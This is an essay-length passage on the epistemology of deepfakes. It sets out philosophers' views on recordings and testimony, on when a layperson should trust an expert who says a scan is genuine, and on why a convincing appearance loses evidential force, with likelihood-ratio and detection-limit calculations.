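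### Recordings as a backstop

Rini is more concerned with how recordings support testimony. She calls them an "epistemic backstop" because people can use them to check what others say, and speakers know this. She distinguishes two ways the backstop works.

In acute correction, a recording exposes a false statement. For months Richard Nixon and his aides denied that he had any part in the Watergate cover-up. He then had to hand over a tape from June 1972 that recorded him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

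Passive regulation doesn't require a recording, because people who know a camera or microphone may be running have a reason to be truthful and careful, even if they aren't honest by character. In May 2017 Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey, who said it was because he had refused to help suppress an investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations, and a month later he admitted he had none. Rini thinks the threat made Comey more credible. Comey surely knew that Nixon had recorded conversations in the same office, so he had a strong reason to tell the truth in case a tape turned up. Rini limits the claim to public events, because few people expect anyone to record what they say at home.

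Rini's argument depends on recordings being independent of testimony. She borrows Cavedon-Taylor's distinction between perceptual and testimonial evidence and treats videos as perceptual, which is why a video can settle a dispute between two people's accounts. If people come to treat videos as they treat paintings, a video becomes one more piece of testimony in the dispute.

She expects this to happen through "backstop crises". VoCo, a program shown in 2017, alters a recording of someone's speech when the user types new words into the transcript. If Nixon had been able to blame VoCo for his tapes, some people would have believed him, and everyone would have learned that a tape doesn't always settle what was said. After a few such episodes, speakers would have less reason to be careful, because they could call any awkward recording a fake. Rini thinks this is a more serious danger than people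 believing fakes, though she admits that her predictions are speculative.

Rini gives four answers to the objection that testimony survived Photoshop. Two are that videos are more gripping than still pictures and that machine learning lets people produce fakes in bulk. Her other two answers are stronger. One is that we can no longer safely assume that matching videos take a long time to fake. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the hundred or more cameras and reporters present had captured it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos were convincing because nobody could have faked a matching pair so quickly. Rini's other strong answer is that video was a backstop for still photographs, because people asked for the video when a picture looked suspicious.

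### The rules of the trade

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, objects that gaining knowledge from recordings has always meant relying on other people. A person who reads a thermometer depends on those who designed, calibrated and maintained it, though not on any one of them in particular. He takes this idea from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg and finds a similar one in Dominic Lopes's work on photography. Lopes notes that we still trust news photographs, although digital manipulation is easy, because news photographers regard manipulation as unprofessional and the profession punishes it. If recordings are trustworthy only because people follow rules about making and sharing them, deepfakes are a new way of breaking those rules. They would make the practice less reliable, but they wouldn't change what kind of evidence a recording is.

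People have broken these rules for as long as there have been photographs. William Mumler used multiple exposures to make pictures of ghosts, and in 1869, after his trial, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871, after the defeat of the Paris Commune, Eugène Appert photographed streets and posed actors separately, replaced the actors' heads with those of real Communards, and sold the results as dated scenes of massacres. In the 1930s a historian still thought they were real photographs of staged events. Film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. That same year, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes". In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* printed "composographs", staged composite pictures of current scandals.

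Press photography nevertheless became fairly reliable. In the 1880s American journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colour to a story. By the late 1890s they were building a professional identity around facts, and the word had become an insult. News photographers later built a similar identity and came to treat manipulating pictures as a breach of the rules. Habgood-Coote concludes that new rules can do at least as much about deepfakes as new technology. He adds that anyone who thinks deepfakes make recordings useless must also think recordings have always been useless.

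Until the 1980s, manufacturers designed photographic film to reproduce white skin, so it misrepresented darker skin even if nobody altered the negative. The manufacturers' choices caused this error, and the photographer's beliefs played no part in it. This is a serious problem for the idea that recordings were once neutral, and it also weakens Walton's second condition.

The precedents are less reassuring about the future. Most involve still photographs, and Rini can reply that film and sound recordings were available to check those for much of the time. The rules that ended faking in newspapers also applied to identifiable people who could lose their reputations and jobs, and people who post anonymously don't face those risks. Habgood-Coote also wrote that convincing deepfakes were hard to make and that most were poor, citing a 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on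 his neck. This is now out of date, as the synthetic chest X-rays from general-purpose image models show. His optimism depends partly on that claim, though his argument about social rules does not.

### Who posted it, and who is disputing it

Harris (2021), in *Video on Demand*, offers a remedy that doesn't require everyone to follow the rules. He argues that the force of a video comes from its source as well as its content. An audience may reject a very realistic video from a dubious source and accept a poor one from a source it trusts, and Harris doesn't expect deepfakes to change this. His later essay, *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, adapts Barry Stroud's thought experiment about a man who wakes in a locked room full of television screens. The man can check whether the screens agree with one another, but not whether they match the world outside. Harris thinks we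 are better off because we can ask who is showing us the pictures. He thinks a video's evidential force has always been like that of testimony, since people could always change a video's speed, hire a lookalike or lie about where the footage came from.

He concedes that people can trust a source too little or too much. Some people refused to believe the footage of the 1969 Moon landing even though trusted broadcasters showed it. Dishonest people can also take control of a trusted channel, as when hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than a hundred others in July 2020 to promote a bitcoin scam. Sorell thinks Harris underestimates how easily people can disguise a source online.

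Sorell nevertheless agrees that the pessimists exaggerate. Don Fallis argues that as fakes multiply, videos carry less information. Sorell replies that the effect depends on which fakes they are and where they circulate. A documentary may use a clearly labelled synthetic Franklin Roosevelt to re-enact things he really did. Deepfakes of a minor Moldovan television actor won't harm a viewer in London who has never heard of him. This is reasonable, but a viewer often can't tell whether the fakes are circulating near her or somewhere else. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) is less optimistic than in his other work, and argues that fakes can threaten knowledge in a place where they are merely likely to exist.

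Sorell argues, against Rini, that recordings are a backstop only for disputed testimony. Suppose Adam is in a bar but leaves a casual acquaintance a voicemail saying that he is working late. The thought that somebody might have filmed him will hardly make him more honest. Sorell also doubts that a modern Nixon tape could cause a crisis. In 1974 most Americans followed a few news sources that largely agreed, while today's audience is too divided to lose faith in recordings all at once. Many people even explained away the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which they could have watched live.

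The last example can also make Rini's fear look less far-fetched, because if people will deny a live broadcast, the backstop had already failed for them. Even if recordings matter only where somebody disputes the facts, those are the cases in which people call in a forensic examiner.

### One clip, two sources

Suppose a clip appears to show a government minister taking an envelope of cash. An anonymous account posts it on Monday, and a national broadcaster airs the same file on Tuesday.

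For Walton, the change of source doesn't affect what people see. If a camera recorded the minister, both audiences see him take the envelope, and if software made the clip, neither does. Moran's contrast has a similar result, since a genuine recording would be as good a document in Monday's anonymous post as in Tuesday's broadcast, whatever the poster's motives. But the newsreader also says that this is the minister, and the broadcaster is accountable for that statement, so Tuesday's audience has testimony as well as a recording. The anonymous poster may have said the same thing, but nobody can hold him accountable for it.

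On Cavedon-Taylor's view, Monday's viewers may start out inclined to believe the clip. If they know how easy such clips are to fake and know nothing about the account, they have an undercutting defeater, which the broadcaster's backing may remove. Harris and Habgood-Coote would both call Tuesday's clip the better evidence, Harris because of the broadcaster's reputation and Habgood-Coote because of the rules its journalists work under. Rini could accept this and still see a loss, because such a clip could once have refuted the minister's denial no matter who leaked it. Now it can do so only for people who trust the broadcaster, and it can't serve as an independent check on the broadcaster. Sorell would expect many of the minister's supporters to dismiss the clip on either day.

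The broadcaster's name helps only if the broadcaster does some work to verify what it shows. If the newsroom copied the file from the anonymous account without asking any questions, Tuesday's viewers are hardly better off than Monday's. They are better off if a journalist has met the person who filmed it, or if the broadcaster reliably refuses to show what it has not checked.

Believing the clip therefore involves both seeing and being told. Viewers find out what it shows by looking, and they may notice a clock on the wall that nobody mentioned to them. But they mostly rely on other people, or on what they know about the source, to tell whether it is actually a recording. Habgood-Coote and Harris are right that this was always so, though, as Rini points out, viewers seldom had to think about it when making a convincing fake video took a great deal of time, money and skill.

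### An expert with only the file

A forensic video examiner might be given the file and told nothing about where it came from. Her content judgement may be excellent, and she may be able to establish that the hand closes on the envelope or that the man's face matches the minister's. But on Walton's view, she is seeing the minister only if a camera filmed him, and the file may not show whether one did. On Habgood-Coote's and Harris's views, she lacks the most important evidence, which is who made the clip and how it reached her. If she tells a court or a newspaper that the clip is genuine, she takes responsibility, in Moran's sense, for more than she could check.

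On Cavedon-Taylor's account, a layperson who has never heard of deepfakes may be justified in believing the clip by default. The examiner knows how good the fakes are, so she has a defeater that the layperson lacks. Oddly, her expertise makes it harder to accept the clip at face value. Rini imagines specialists arguing on television for weeks over a lip movement or a partial blink, until the public divides along party lines.

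Harris writes that nothing internal to a video guarantees its accuracy, but an examiner can still find good evidence in it. In a 2022 deepfake of Vladimir Putin, the teeth popped in and out of view, and anyone who noticed had a strong reason to call it a fake. An examiner who finds no such fault has learned much less, because a good fake wouldn't have one either. A digital signature may help her, but then she is relying on a record of the file's origin, not its appearance.

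Rini retells an old case in which the experts seem to have understood this. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in West Yorkshire. He had first sent the negatives to technicians at Kodak, who found no signs of faking but refused to certify the pictures as authentic. Conan Doyle considered whether the girls had posed cardboard drawings but decided they had not, partly because people who knew one of the girls vouched for her frankness. Sixty years later the women admitted that they had. The negatives were genuine recordings, as the technicians' examination had suggested, but Conan Doyle had relied partly on the girl's character to judge whether the scene was staged.

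## When should a layperson believe an expert who says that something is genuine?

An insurance company receives a claim for a broken wrist, with an X-ray attached. The claims handler has read about fabricated X-rays, so he sends this one to a radiologist and asks whether it is genuine. She answers, "This scan is real." He can't read X-rays and doesn't know what a fake one would look like. Unlike Kodak's technicians, who refused to certify the fairy photographs, the radiologist has given a verdict, and the handler must decide how much to trust it.

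### Believing on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) defends people in the handler's position. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, but he has no evidence of his own for either belief. Nobody has time to collect the evidence for everything they believe. Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, and that this makes it rational for the layperson to believe the claim too, even if they could never carry out the expert's inquiry or understand its results. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

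He also argues that where there are experts, a rational layperson should not make up his own mind, because he would be replacing a better-informed opinion with a less informed one. The layperson may raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether they are any good. The main exception is evidence about the expert as a person, for example that she is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such evidence matters more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test her arguments directly.

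Experts depend on trust too. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team split into five groups to examine more than two million pictures from a particle detector, and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single author could have done the work, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

On Hardwig's account, a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain for the claim that the X-ray shows a fracture ends with the radiologist, who can see the break. But the chain for the claim that it is a genuine X-ray of the claimant should end with whoever positioned his arm and took the picture. If the radiologist has never been in touch with that person and can judge only by how the image looks, there may be nobody in the chain with good evidence that the scan is real.

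Hardwig also says that the layperson's reasons are evidence only that the expert knows what she is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and counts the layperson's reasons as evidence for the claim. On either view, the handler needs some reason to think that the radiologist can tell real scans from fake ones.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

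Hardwig called the layperson's trust "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this was too pessimistic and asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. If a second radiologist tells the handler that the scan is fake, the handler might use the five kinds of evidence Goldman lists: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

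Much of what an expert says to support her view is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But the novice may be able to tell whether two experts answer each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns, however, that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching.

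Judgements made by eye do badly in this kind of contest. "It looks real to me" gives the handler nothing to check and the other expert nothing to answer. The radiologist may not know which features of the image persuaded her, just as the nurses at first couldn't say how they recognised infections, and any reasons she gives under questioning may be ones she thought of after making the judgement. Arguing that a scan is fake is also easier than arguing that it is real. The second radiologist can point to an odd edge on the bone, which the handler can then see too, but the first can only say that she looked for faults and found none. Genuine images also contain oddities, so the sceptic may win the argument even when the scan is genuine.

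Goldman's comparison of experts with eyewitnesses suggests a better way to assess experts. A juror can't check what a witness saw, but can find out whether the witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. A layperson can likewise ask whether a radiologist examined the original file or a compressed copy, and whether anyone has tested how well she detects fake scans.

A claims handler could ask ten more radiologists whether an X-ray is genuine. Goldman argues that the number of experts who agree doesn't count for much by itself, because repeating a rumour doesn't make it more credible and a guru's followers add nothing to what the guru says. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Even radiologists who have never met can fail this condition. If they all trained on genuine scans and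 all overlook the same trace of forgery, a fake that deceives one will deceive the rest. The handler would probably learn more from calling the clinic where the claimant says he had the X-ray.

Goldman treats a qualification as a form of agreement among established experts, who award it to people who have mastered their field's methods and basic facts. A radiologist's certificate is therefore evidence that other radiologists think she can read scans. It is little evidence that she can recognise fabricated ones unless her training or examinations included some. A certificate in forensic image analysis would be more relevant, but Goldman also notes that people sometimes call someone an expert merely for knowing the evidence and opinions in a field. A person could know all the published research on synthetic X-rays and still be unable to spot one.

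Of the kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge an expert, evidence about the expert's interests is weakened least when the question is whether something is genuine, because a layperson can find out who pays the expert without knowing the expert's field. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An art historian who receives a share of the sale price when she declares a painting genuine deserves similar caution, as does a radiologist who gets regular work from an insurer that saves money whenever she calls a scan fake.

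An honest expert with nothing to gain can still be fooled, so a lack of bias is no evidence of skill. A whole field may also share a bias, which a layperson can't detect by comparing its experts with one another. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate to outsiders how strong their evidence is. People who authenticate things for a living have a similar reason to exaggerate how much they can tell by looking.

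Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check whether an expert was right without being able to work out the answer themselves, because a question that only experts can answer now may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

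A radiologist's judgements about what a scan shows often become easy to check. If she says there is a tumour, a surgeon may later find it. Her judgement that the scan is genuine usually isn't tested like this. If she accepts a good fake, the insurer pays the claim and closes the file, and probably nobody discovers the mistake.

Suppose an expert has passed 200 scans as real, but 20 were fakes and only two of those have been discovered. She appears to have been right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Someone who had approved the same 200 files without opening them would have the same record. If forgers improve and investigators expose fewer fakes, her apparent record will get better even as her judgement gets worse.

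A test that mixes known fakes with genuine scans avoids this problem, because the organisers already know which are which. It can also catch an expert who calls everything real, or everything fake. How far the handler can rely on the result depends on whether the fakes in the test resemble those forgers use now.

### Should the expert's word replace the layperson's own reasons?

Suppose the handler thinks the X-ray looks suspiciously clean, but the radiologist tells him it is real. According to Linda Zagzebski, if he ought to treat the radiologist as an authority on the question, he should give his own impression no weight. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* examines this view, on which an authority's belief gives other people a *preemptive* reason, one that "replaces other reasons the subject has" instead of being added to them. *Epistemic interdependence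 or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes Thomas Grundmann, who likewise holds that we should stop using our own reasoning as evidence once we know what an authority believes.

Zagzebski adapts her main argument from Joseph Raz's discussion of whether to sell some shares. Suppose all you know about an adviser is that she makes the right decision more often than you do. If you always follow her, you will make mistakes as rarely as she does. If you sometimes overrule her, you will do worse, because in those cases you are relying on the less reliable judge.

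Keren agrees that authorities give preemptive reasons but thinks this argument for the view fails. A shareholder must either sell or keep the shares, whereas a believer can also suspend judgement. Suppose the radiologist is right about 90 scans in 100, the handler is right about 70, and their mistakes are independent. If he always follows her, he will have 10 false beliefs. If he believes her only when his own impression agrees with hers, he will have three, but he will reach no conclusion about 34 scans, including 27 that she judged correctly. Whether he should do this depends on how much worse a false belief is than no belief. An insurer that can ask for a new X-ray may well prefer to wait.

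Keren also argues that someone can be more reliable than a layperson without being an authority. He imagines Al, who is hopeless on some subject, and Sue, a student who is slightly less hopeless. Al knows he would do a little better by believing Sue than by thinking for himself, but this doesn't justify him in believing her. On Keren's account, an authority lets other people base their beliefs on her good reasons, so she must have good reasons herself.

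This is a problem for the handler. The radiologist has excellent reasons for saying that the image shows a fracture, but she may be in Sue's position when she says that the image is real. The radiologists whom Wang and colleagues tested missed most of the synthetic X-rays. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to settle a dispute between experts on his own, since their training is assumed to give them a significant edge. When the dispute is about authenticity, we need separate evidence that their training gives them that edge.

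The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a hearer credits a speaker with knowledge "within the limits of presumed competence". Someone competent to say what a scan shows may not be competent to say where it came from. Goldman imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed, listening to a man describe the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a radiologist who has only the file can see the image, but if a good fake would look the same to her, she can't tell by looking whether it came from a patient.

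The radiologist's expertise helps somewhat in judging whether a scan is genuine, because knowledge of anatomy can expose a fake. If she says that no real wrist could have bones in that arrangement, she is speaking within her competence, and the handler should defer to her. She has less authority when she says that a scan is genuine, because a fake can be anatomically perfect.

The layperson may even have better evidence than the expert. A patient loses little by ignoring his own opinion of the grey shapes on his X-ray, but he knows whether anybody X-rayed his wrist last Tuesday. If a scan with that date appears in his record and he spent the day at home, he shouldn't discount his memory because a radiologist finds the image convincing. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* objects that talk of experts' superior abilities fits too easily with ranking people by intelligence. Here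 the patient knows more than the radiologist simply because he remembers where he was that day.

Keren points out that trust also affects what people check. Someone who trusts a babysitter sees her trustworthiness as a reason not to install hidden cameras. Similarly, a handler who trusts the radiologist on authenticity will see less need to call the clinic, and may skip the one check that would have exposed the fraud.

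### When the expert is synthetic

We have assumed so far that the radiologist is a real person. Goldman recalls that in Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Today the pretender may be a cloned voice on the phone, or a specialist who exists only as a photograph, a biography and some quotations that software wrote.

Álvarez (2026), in *Saber cómo* ("Know-how"), distinguishes the output of generative AI from expert testimony, using two kinds of trust described by the philosopher Paul Faulkner. We trust a thermometer in the predictive sense, because we expect its reading to be right. We trust a doctor in a further, affective sense, because we expect her to answer carefully out of regard for our dependence on her. If she prescribes the wrong medicine, we can complain to the hospital or sue. Álvarez argues that generative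 AI deserves only predictive trust, since it can't take responsibility for what it produces. He calls its output quasi-testimony, a term he takes from Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman. Quasi-testimony is, roughly, the output of a machine built to produce something that seems like testimony to its audience and follows similar norms.

He then separates a *virtualised expert*, a real specialist who appears online, from a *digital pseudo-expert*, an AI product that simulates one. In one of his invented cases, a student called Pedro wonders whether he still needs to go to algebra lectures, because he has found a professor on YouTube who explains the subject better. Pedro has seen a picture of the professor's doctoral certificate, but an AI system generated the professor, the lessons and the certificate. Álvarez worries that Pedro could end up with justified true beliefs that aren't knowledge. Algebra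 is a fairly mild case, because a student can check a proof himself by working through it. The claims handler can't check "This scan is real" that way, so he depends much more on the claim coming from a competent person.

Álvarez's categories fit less well when a fraudster types the words and software speaks them in a real radiologist's voice. This is testimony, because a person is lying, but it is not the radiologist's. If the handler looks her up, he may find excellent credentials, no conflict of interest and a long record of success, but none of this is evidence about the caller. He needs to ring the hospital on a number he found independently. An invented specialist has no real record, but her creator can fabricate a website, certificates and colleagues who agree with her.

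In May 2025 the magazine *Wired* published an article under the name Margaux Blanchard about couples who hold their weddings inside the video game Minecraft. It quoted an invented specialist, Jessica Hu, supposedly an ordained officiant in Chicago who specialised in online ceremonies. *Press Gazette*, a British trade publication for journalists, reported in August that it could find no sign that Hu existed. *Wired* had already withdrawn the article, and it explained that the piece was an AI fabrication. Its editors had become suspicious when the writer could not provide the details they needed for payment. Two AI-detection programs then rated the text as probably human. The magazine admitted that nobody had properly fact-checked the article. Perhaps nobody tried to telephone Hu because little depended on what an expert in Minecraft weddings said.

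Álvarez thinks people can learn to avoid such mistakes. In another invented case, a couple give much of their savings to a surgeon on Facebook who says he needs money to patent a cancer vaccine. Their son Manuel suspects a deepfake. He could point out odd fingers or unnatural speech in the video, or he could explain that doctors don't usually raise money for vaccines through personal profiles, and look for reports from other victims. For Álvarez, knowing how to tell a deepfake from a real expert means being able to make such checks in practice, and it takes a "digital sensibility" that people develop through experience. He adds that the parents' confidence is typical, citing research by Köbis and colleagues in which people tended to mistake deepfakes for authentic videos and overestimated their ability to detect them.

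Manuel's checks on the surgeon's story are better than his checks on the video. Odd fingers will disappear as the software improves, and people get better at spotting them only if they find out when they were wrong. However good the video looked, it would still be strange for a surgeon to finance a vaccine in this way. Álvarez places much of the responsibility on the audience, though he says institutions should also encourage good use of the technology. An elderly couple can't be expected to do the work of a newspaper's fact-checkers, and *Wired* shows that professionals sometimes fail to do it too.

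### Can an AI system be an authority?

The handler might also knowingly ask an AI system his question. He must then decide whether to defer to it as he would to a specialist.

Some philosophers argue that a layperson may trust an AI system as he would an expert, because he can't follow how either one works and has to trust both without understanding them. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, Opacity, and Trust in AI Systems*, rejects this analogy and denies that a shared degree of opacity makes both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They think her objections fail, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

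This disagreement is partly about words. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. He proposes keeping these definitions but treating an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier whenever this helps to work out how far to rely on it. The handler can then apply Goldman's questions to the system. Its track record on labelled fakes may be better than any radiologist's, but two systems built from the same data may share a blind spot, just as two radiologists may.

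Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, start from theories of trustworthy testimony and propose three conditions for relying on an AI output, in addition to accuracy:

- *Epistemic humility:* the system makes clear when its answer is uncertain or outside its competence, and what the user should do about it.
- *Epistemic access:* the user can inspect the evidence for the answer, question it and contest it.
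- *Resistance to epistemic injustice:* the system treats users and the people affected as having knowledge of their own, and does not discount it.

They consider all three conditions necessary. A program that labels the X-ray "98% authentic" without giving grounds would fail the second, however accurate it was. That condition seems too strict if independent tests have shown that the program is reliable on fakes of the same kind, since people reasonably trust thermometers they can't question. But the handler will rarely know which kind of fake he has been sent, and a list of what the system had checked and what it couldn't check would help him decide whether to call the clinic.

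## Why does a convincing appearance stop being evidence?

A claims handler who receives a convincing X-ray of a broken wrist has some reason to believe that the claimant's wrist was broken. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the handler would be to receive such an image if the wrist were broken, and how likely if it weren't. When few people could fake an X-ray, he was very unlikely to receive a convincing one if the wrist wasn't broken. Generative models make this more likely, so a convincing image is now weaker evidence, even if it is genuine and looks the same as it would have before.

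### Fallis and the snakes

Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that fakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about something when it changes how probable that thing is.

If R is a recording and S is the event it depicts, P(R|S) is the probability of R if S happened, and P(R|not-S) is the probability of R if S didn't happen. R carries the information that S happened only if P(R|S) is greater than P(R|not-S). The likelihood ratio, P(R|S) divided by P(R|not-S), measures how strongly R supports S. If the ratio is 1, R is no evidence either way. Carlson notes that a ratio below 1 would make R evidence against S, and that R would carry as much information as possible if P(R|not-S) were zero, because false positives would then be impossible.

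P(R|not-S) depends on the viewer as well as on the number of fakes. Someone good at recognising fakes will seldom accept one, even when fakes are common. R must therefore mean that an apparent recording of S reaches the viewer and the viewer takes it for genuine. Defining R this way lets the account include expertise, since the same clip can carry more information to an expert than to a novice.

Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that look dangerous. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright rings, which predators learn to avoid. Some king snakes have similar rings but no venom, which biologists call Batesian mimicry. Where there are many king snakes, rings are weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. Predators seem to respond to these proportions. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes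 a field study in which attacks on ringed snakes gradually increased towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes are rare.

Harris adds that a king snake's pattern may make rings less informative to a novice but not to a snake scientist. According to UT Austin, a ringed snake in North America is a coral snake if its red and yellow rings touch, and otherwise a king snake. Knowing this rule is an advantage because the mimic's rings are in a different order. If king snakes evolved the same order, the rule would be useless even to a snake scientist.

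### A worked example

Suppose 1,100 government ministers are accused of accepting an envelope of cash, as the minister in the clip appears to do, and that 100 are guilty and 1,000 are innocent. Before anyone sees a clip, the odds that an accused minister is guilty are 1 to 10. If a convincing clip turns up for 60 of the guilty ministers, P(R|S) is 0.6.

If fakes are hard to make, perhaps only 10 of the innocent ministers will face a clip that viewers accept, so P(R|not-S) is 0.01 and the likelihood ratio is 60. Of the 70 ministers with a clip against them, 60 are guilty, or about 86%. If fakes become easy to make and 300 of the innocent ministers face one, the ratio falls to 2. There are now 360 clips, including the same 60 genuine ones, so only about 17% of the ministers in them are guilty.

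We can get the same results by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 10 become 6 to 1 when the ratio is 60, and 1 to 5 when it is 2.

| Who judges the clips | P(accepted clip, if innocent) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, given an accepted clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, when fakes are rare | 0.01 | 60 | 86% |
| A novice, when fakes are common | 0.30 | 2 | 17% |
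| An expert who rejects half the fakes | 0.15 | 4 | 29% |
| An expert who rejects 29 fakes in 30 | 0.01 | 60 | 86% |

If a forensic examiner rejects half the fakes, her acceptance of a clip is evidence twice as strong as a novice's. But most of the ministers in the clips she accepts are still innocent. She would have to reject 290 of the 300 fakes to make an accepted clip as informative as it was when fakes were rare. If she rejects no more fakes than a novice does, she has no advantage on this question.

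The table is also based on the assumption that she never rejects a genuine clip. If she rejects a fifth of the genuine clips along with half the fakes, the ratio drops from 4 to 3.2. If she grows so suspicious that she rejects half of both, it returns to 2, which is no better than the novice's. Suspicion raises the ratio only if she rejects a larger share of the fakes than of the genuine clips.

### Software that learns to pass for the real thing

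P(R|not-S) has risen partly because faking has become cheaper. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) described the expense of faking video as part of the basis for trusting it, and cheaper fakes remove that basis. Unlike earlier tools, generative models are also trained to imitate genuine material, which makes their fakes hard to reject.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) described an early method in which an image generator was trained against a second program, the discriminator, which was trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. The generator turned random numbers into images. The discriminator received a mixture of real and generated images and estimated the probability that each was real. Training alternated many times between adjusting the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate and adjusting the generator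 to make the discriminator err more often. The researchers compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

They also worked out where this contest would end under ideal conditions. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the probability

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_real(x) and p_gen(x) say how common such an image is among real and generated images. If a certain kind of image is three times as common among the real ones, the discriminator should answer 3/4. The generator does best when the two are equally common for every x. The discriminator then answers 1/2 every time, so it can do no better than toss a coin. In the terms of Fallis's argument, the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.

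This proof assumes programs of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real programs meet neither condition, and in 2014 the method produced only small images, such as handwritten digits and faces. Many later image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in stages and don't need a discriminator. They are still trained to match the patterns in real images, so if that training succeeded perfectly, an examiner could not tell their images from real ones by appearance.

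### How good could any detector be?

For models that fall short of the ideal end point, the limit depends on how far short they fall. The total variation distance measures this gap. Any rule that sorts all possible images into two piles will put some share of the real images and some share of the synthetic ones in the first pile. The distance is the largest difference between those two shares that any rule can produce. It is 0 if real and synthetic images have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions never overlap.

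A detector divides images into piles, so this distance limits how well it can tell fake from genuine. As *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, the share of fakes it catches can exceed the share of genuine items it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV). If half the items are fake, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, so the best detector is right 75% of the time at a distance of 0.5 and 55% of the time at 0.1. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to images and video in *Rethinking Visual Provenance*.

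The limit also applies to people who judge by the image alone. The examiner could reject half the fakes and no genuine clips only if the distance were at least 0.5. At a distance of 0.1, anyone who rejects half the fakes must also reject at least 40% of the genuine clips. The likelihood ratio is then at most 2.4, and a minister accused in a clip the examiner accepts has about a 19% chance of being guilty, compared with 17% for a clip the novice accepts.

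In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) used the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to set a limit on detectors. They proved that the probability of a detector rating a randomly chosen AI text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one can't exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. A detector needs a distance of more than 0.5 to reach 90%. In all their experiments, the estimated distance shrank as language models became more advanced.

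The formula doesn't give the distance for X-rays, and Gao and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee that a trained detector will find the best rule. A detector may therefore do much worse than the limit, but the limit itself may be high. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) proved that once the distributions of real and generated images match, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class. They also trained diffusion models on 19 sets of images and tested six kinds of detector on the images these produced. The best detector, a large network retrained for each set, was nearly perfect on most of them. On medical images of organs, all the detectors became very accurate when the resolution rose from 32 to 128 pixels a side, probably because the generator left more errors in the fine detail.

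The detectors had a great advantage because they trained on many labelled fakes from the same generator that produced the test images, which is practice a radiologist seldom gets. But the experiment does show that the ideal end point poorly describes the generators it tested. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) goes further and relies on the hypothesis that a significant gap between real and generated images will always remain. If that is true, detection will always be possible in principle. But the hypothesis is an assumption about future generators, and a gap that only software can find doesn't help someone who judges by eye.

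A better reply to the pessimists doesn't assume a large gap. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that as long as the distance is above zero, enough independent samples from the same source make detection possible. For example, if you are trying to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time, your best guess will be right only 52.5% of the time after one toss, but about 94% of the time after 1,000 tosses. As collections of samples grow, small differences add up, and the total variation distance between the collections approaches 1 exponentially fast.

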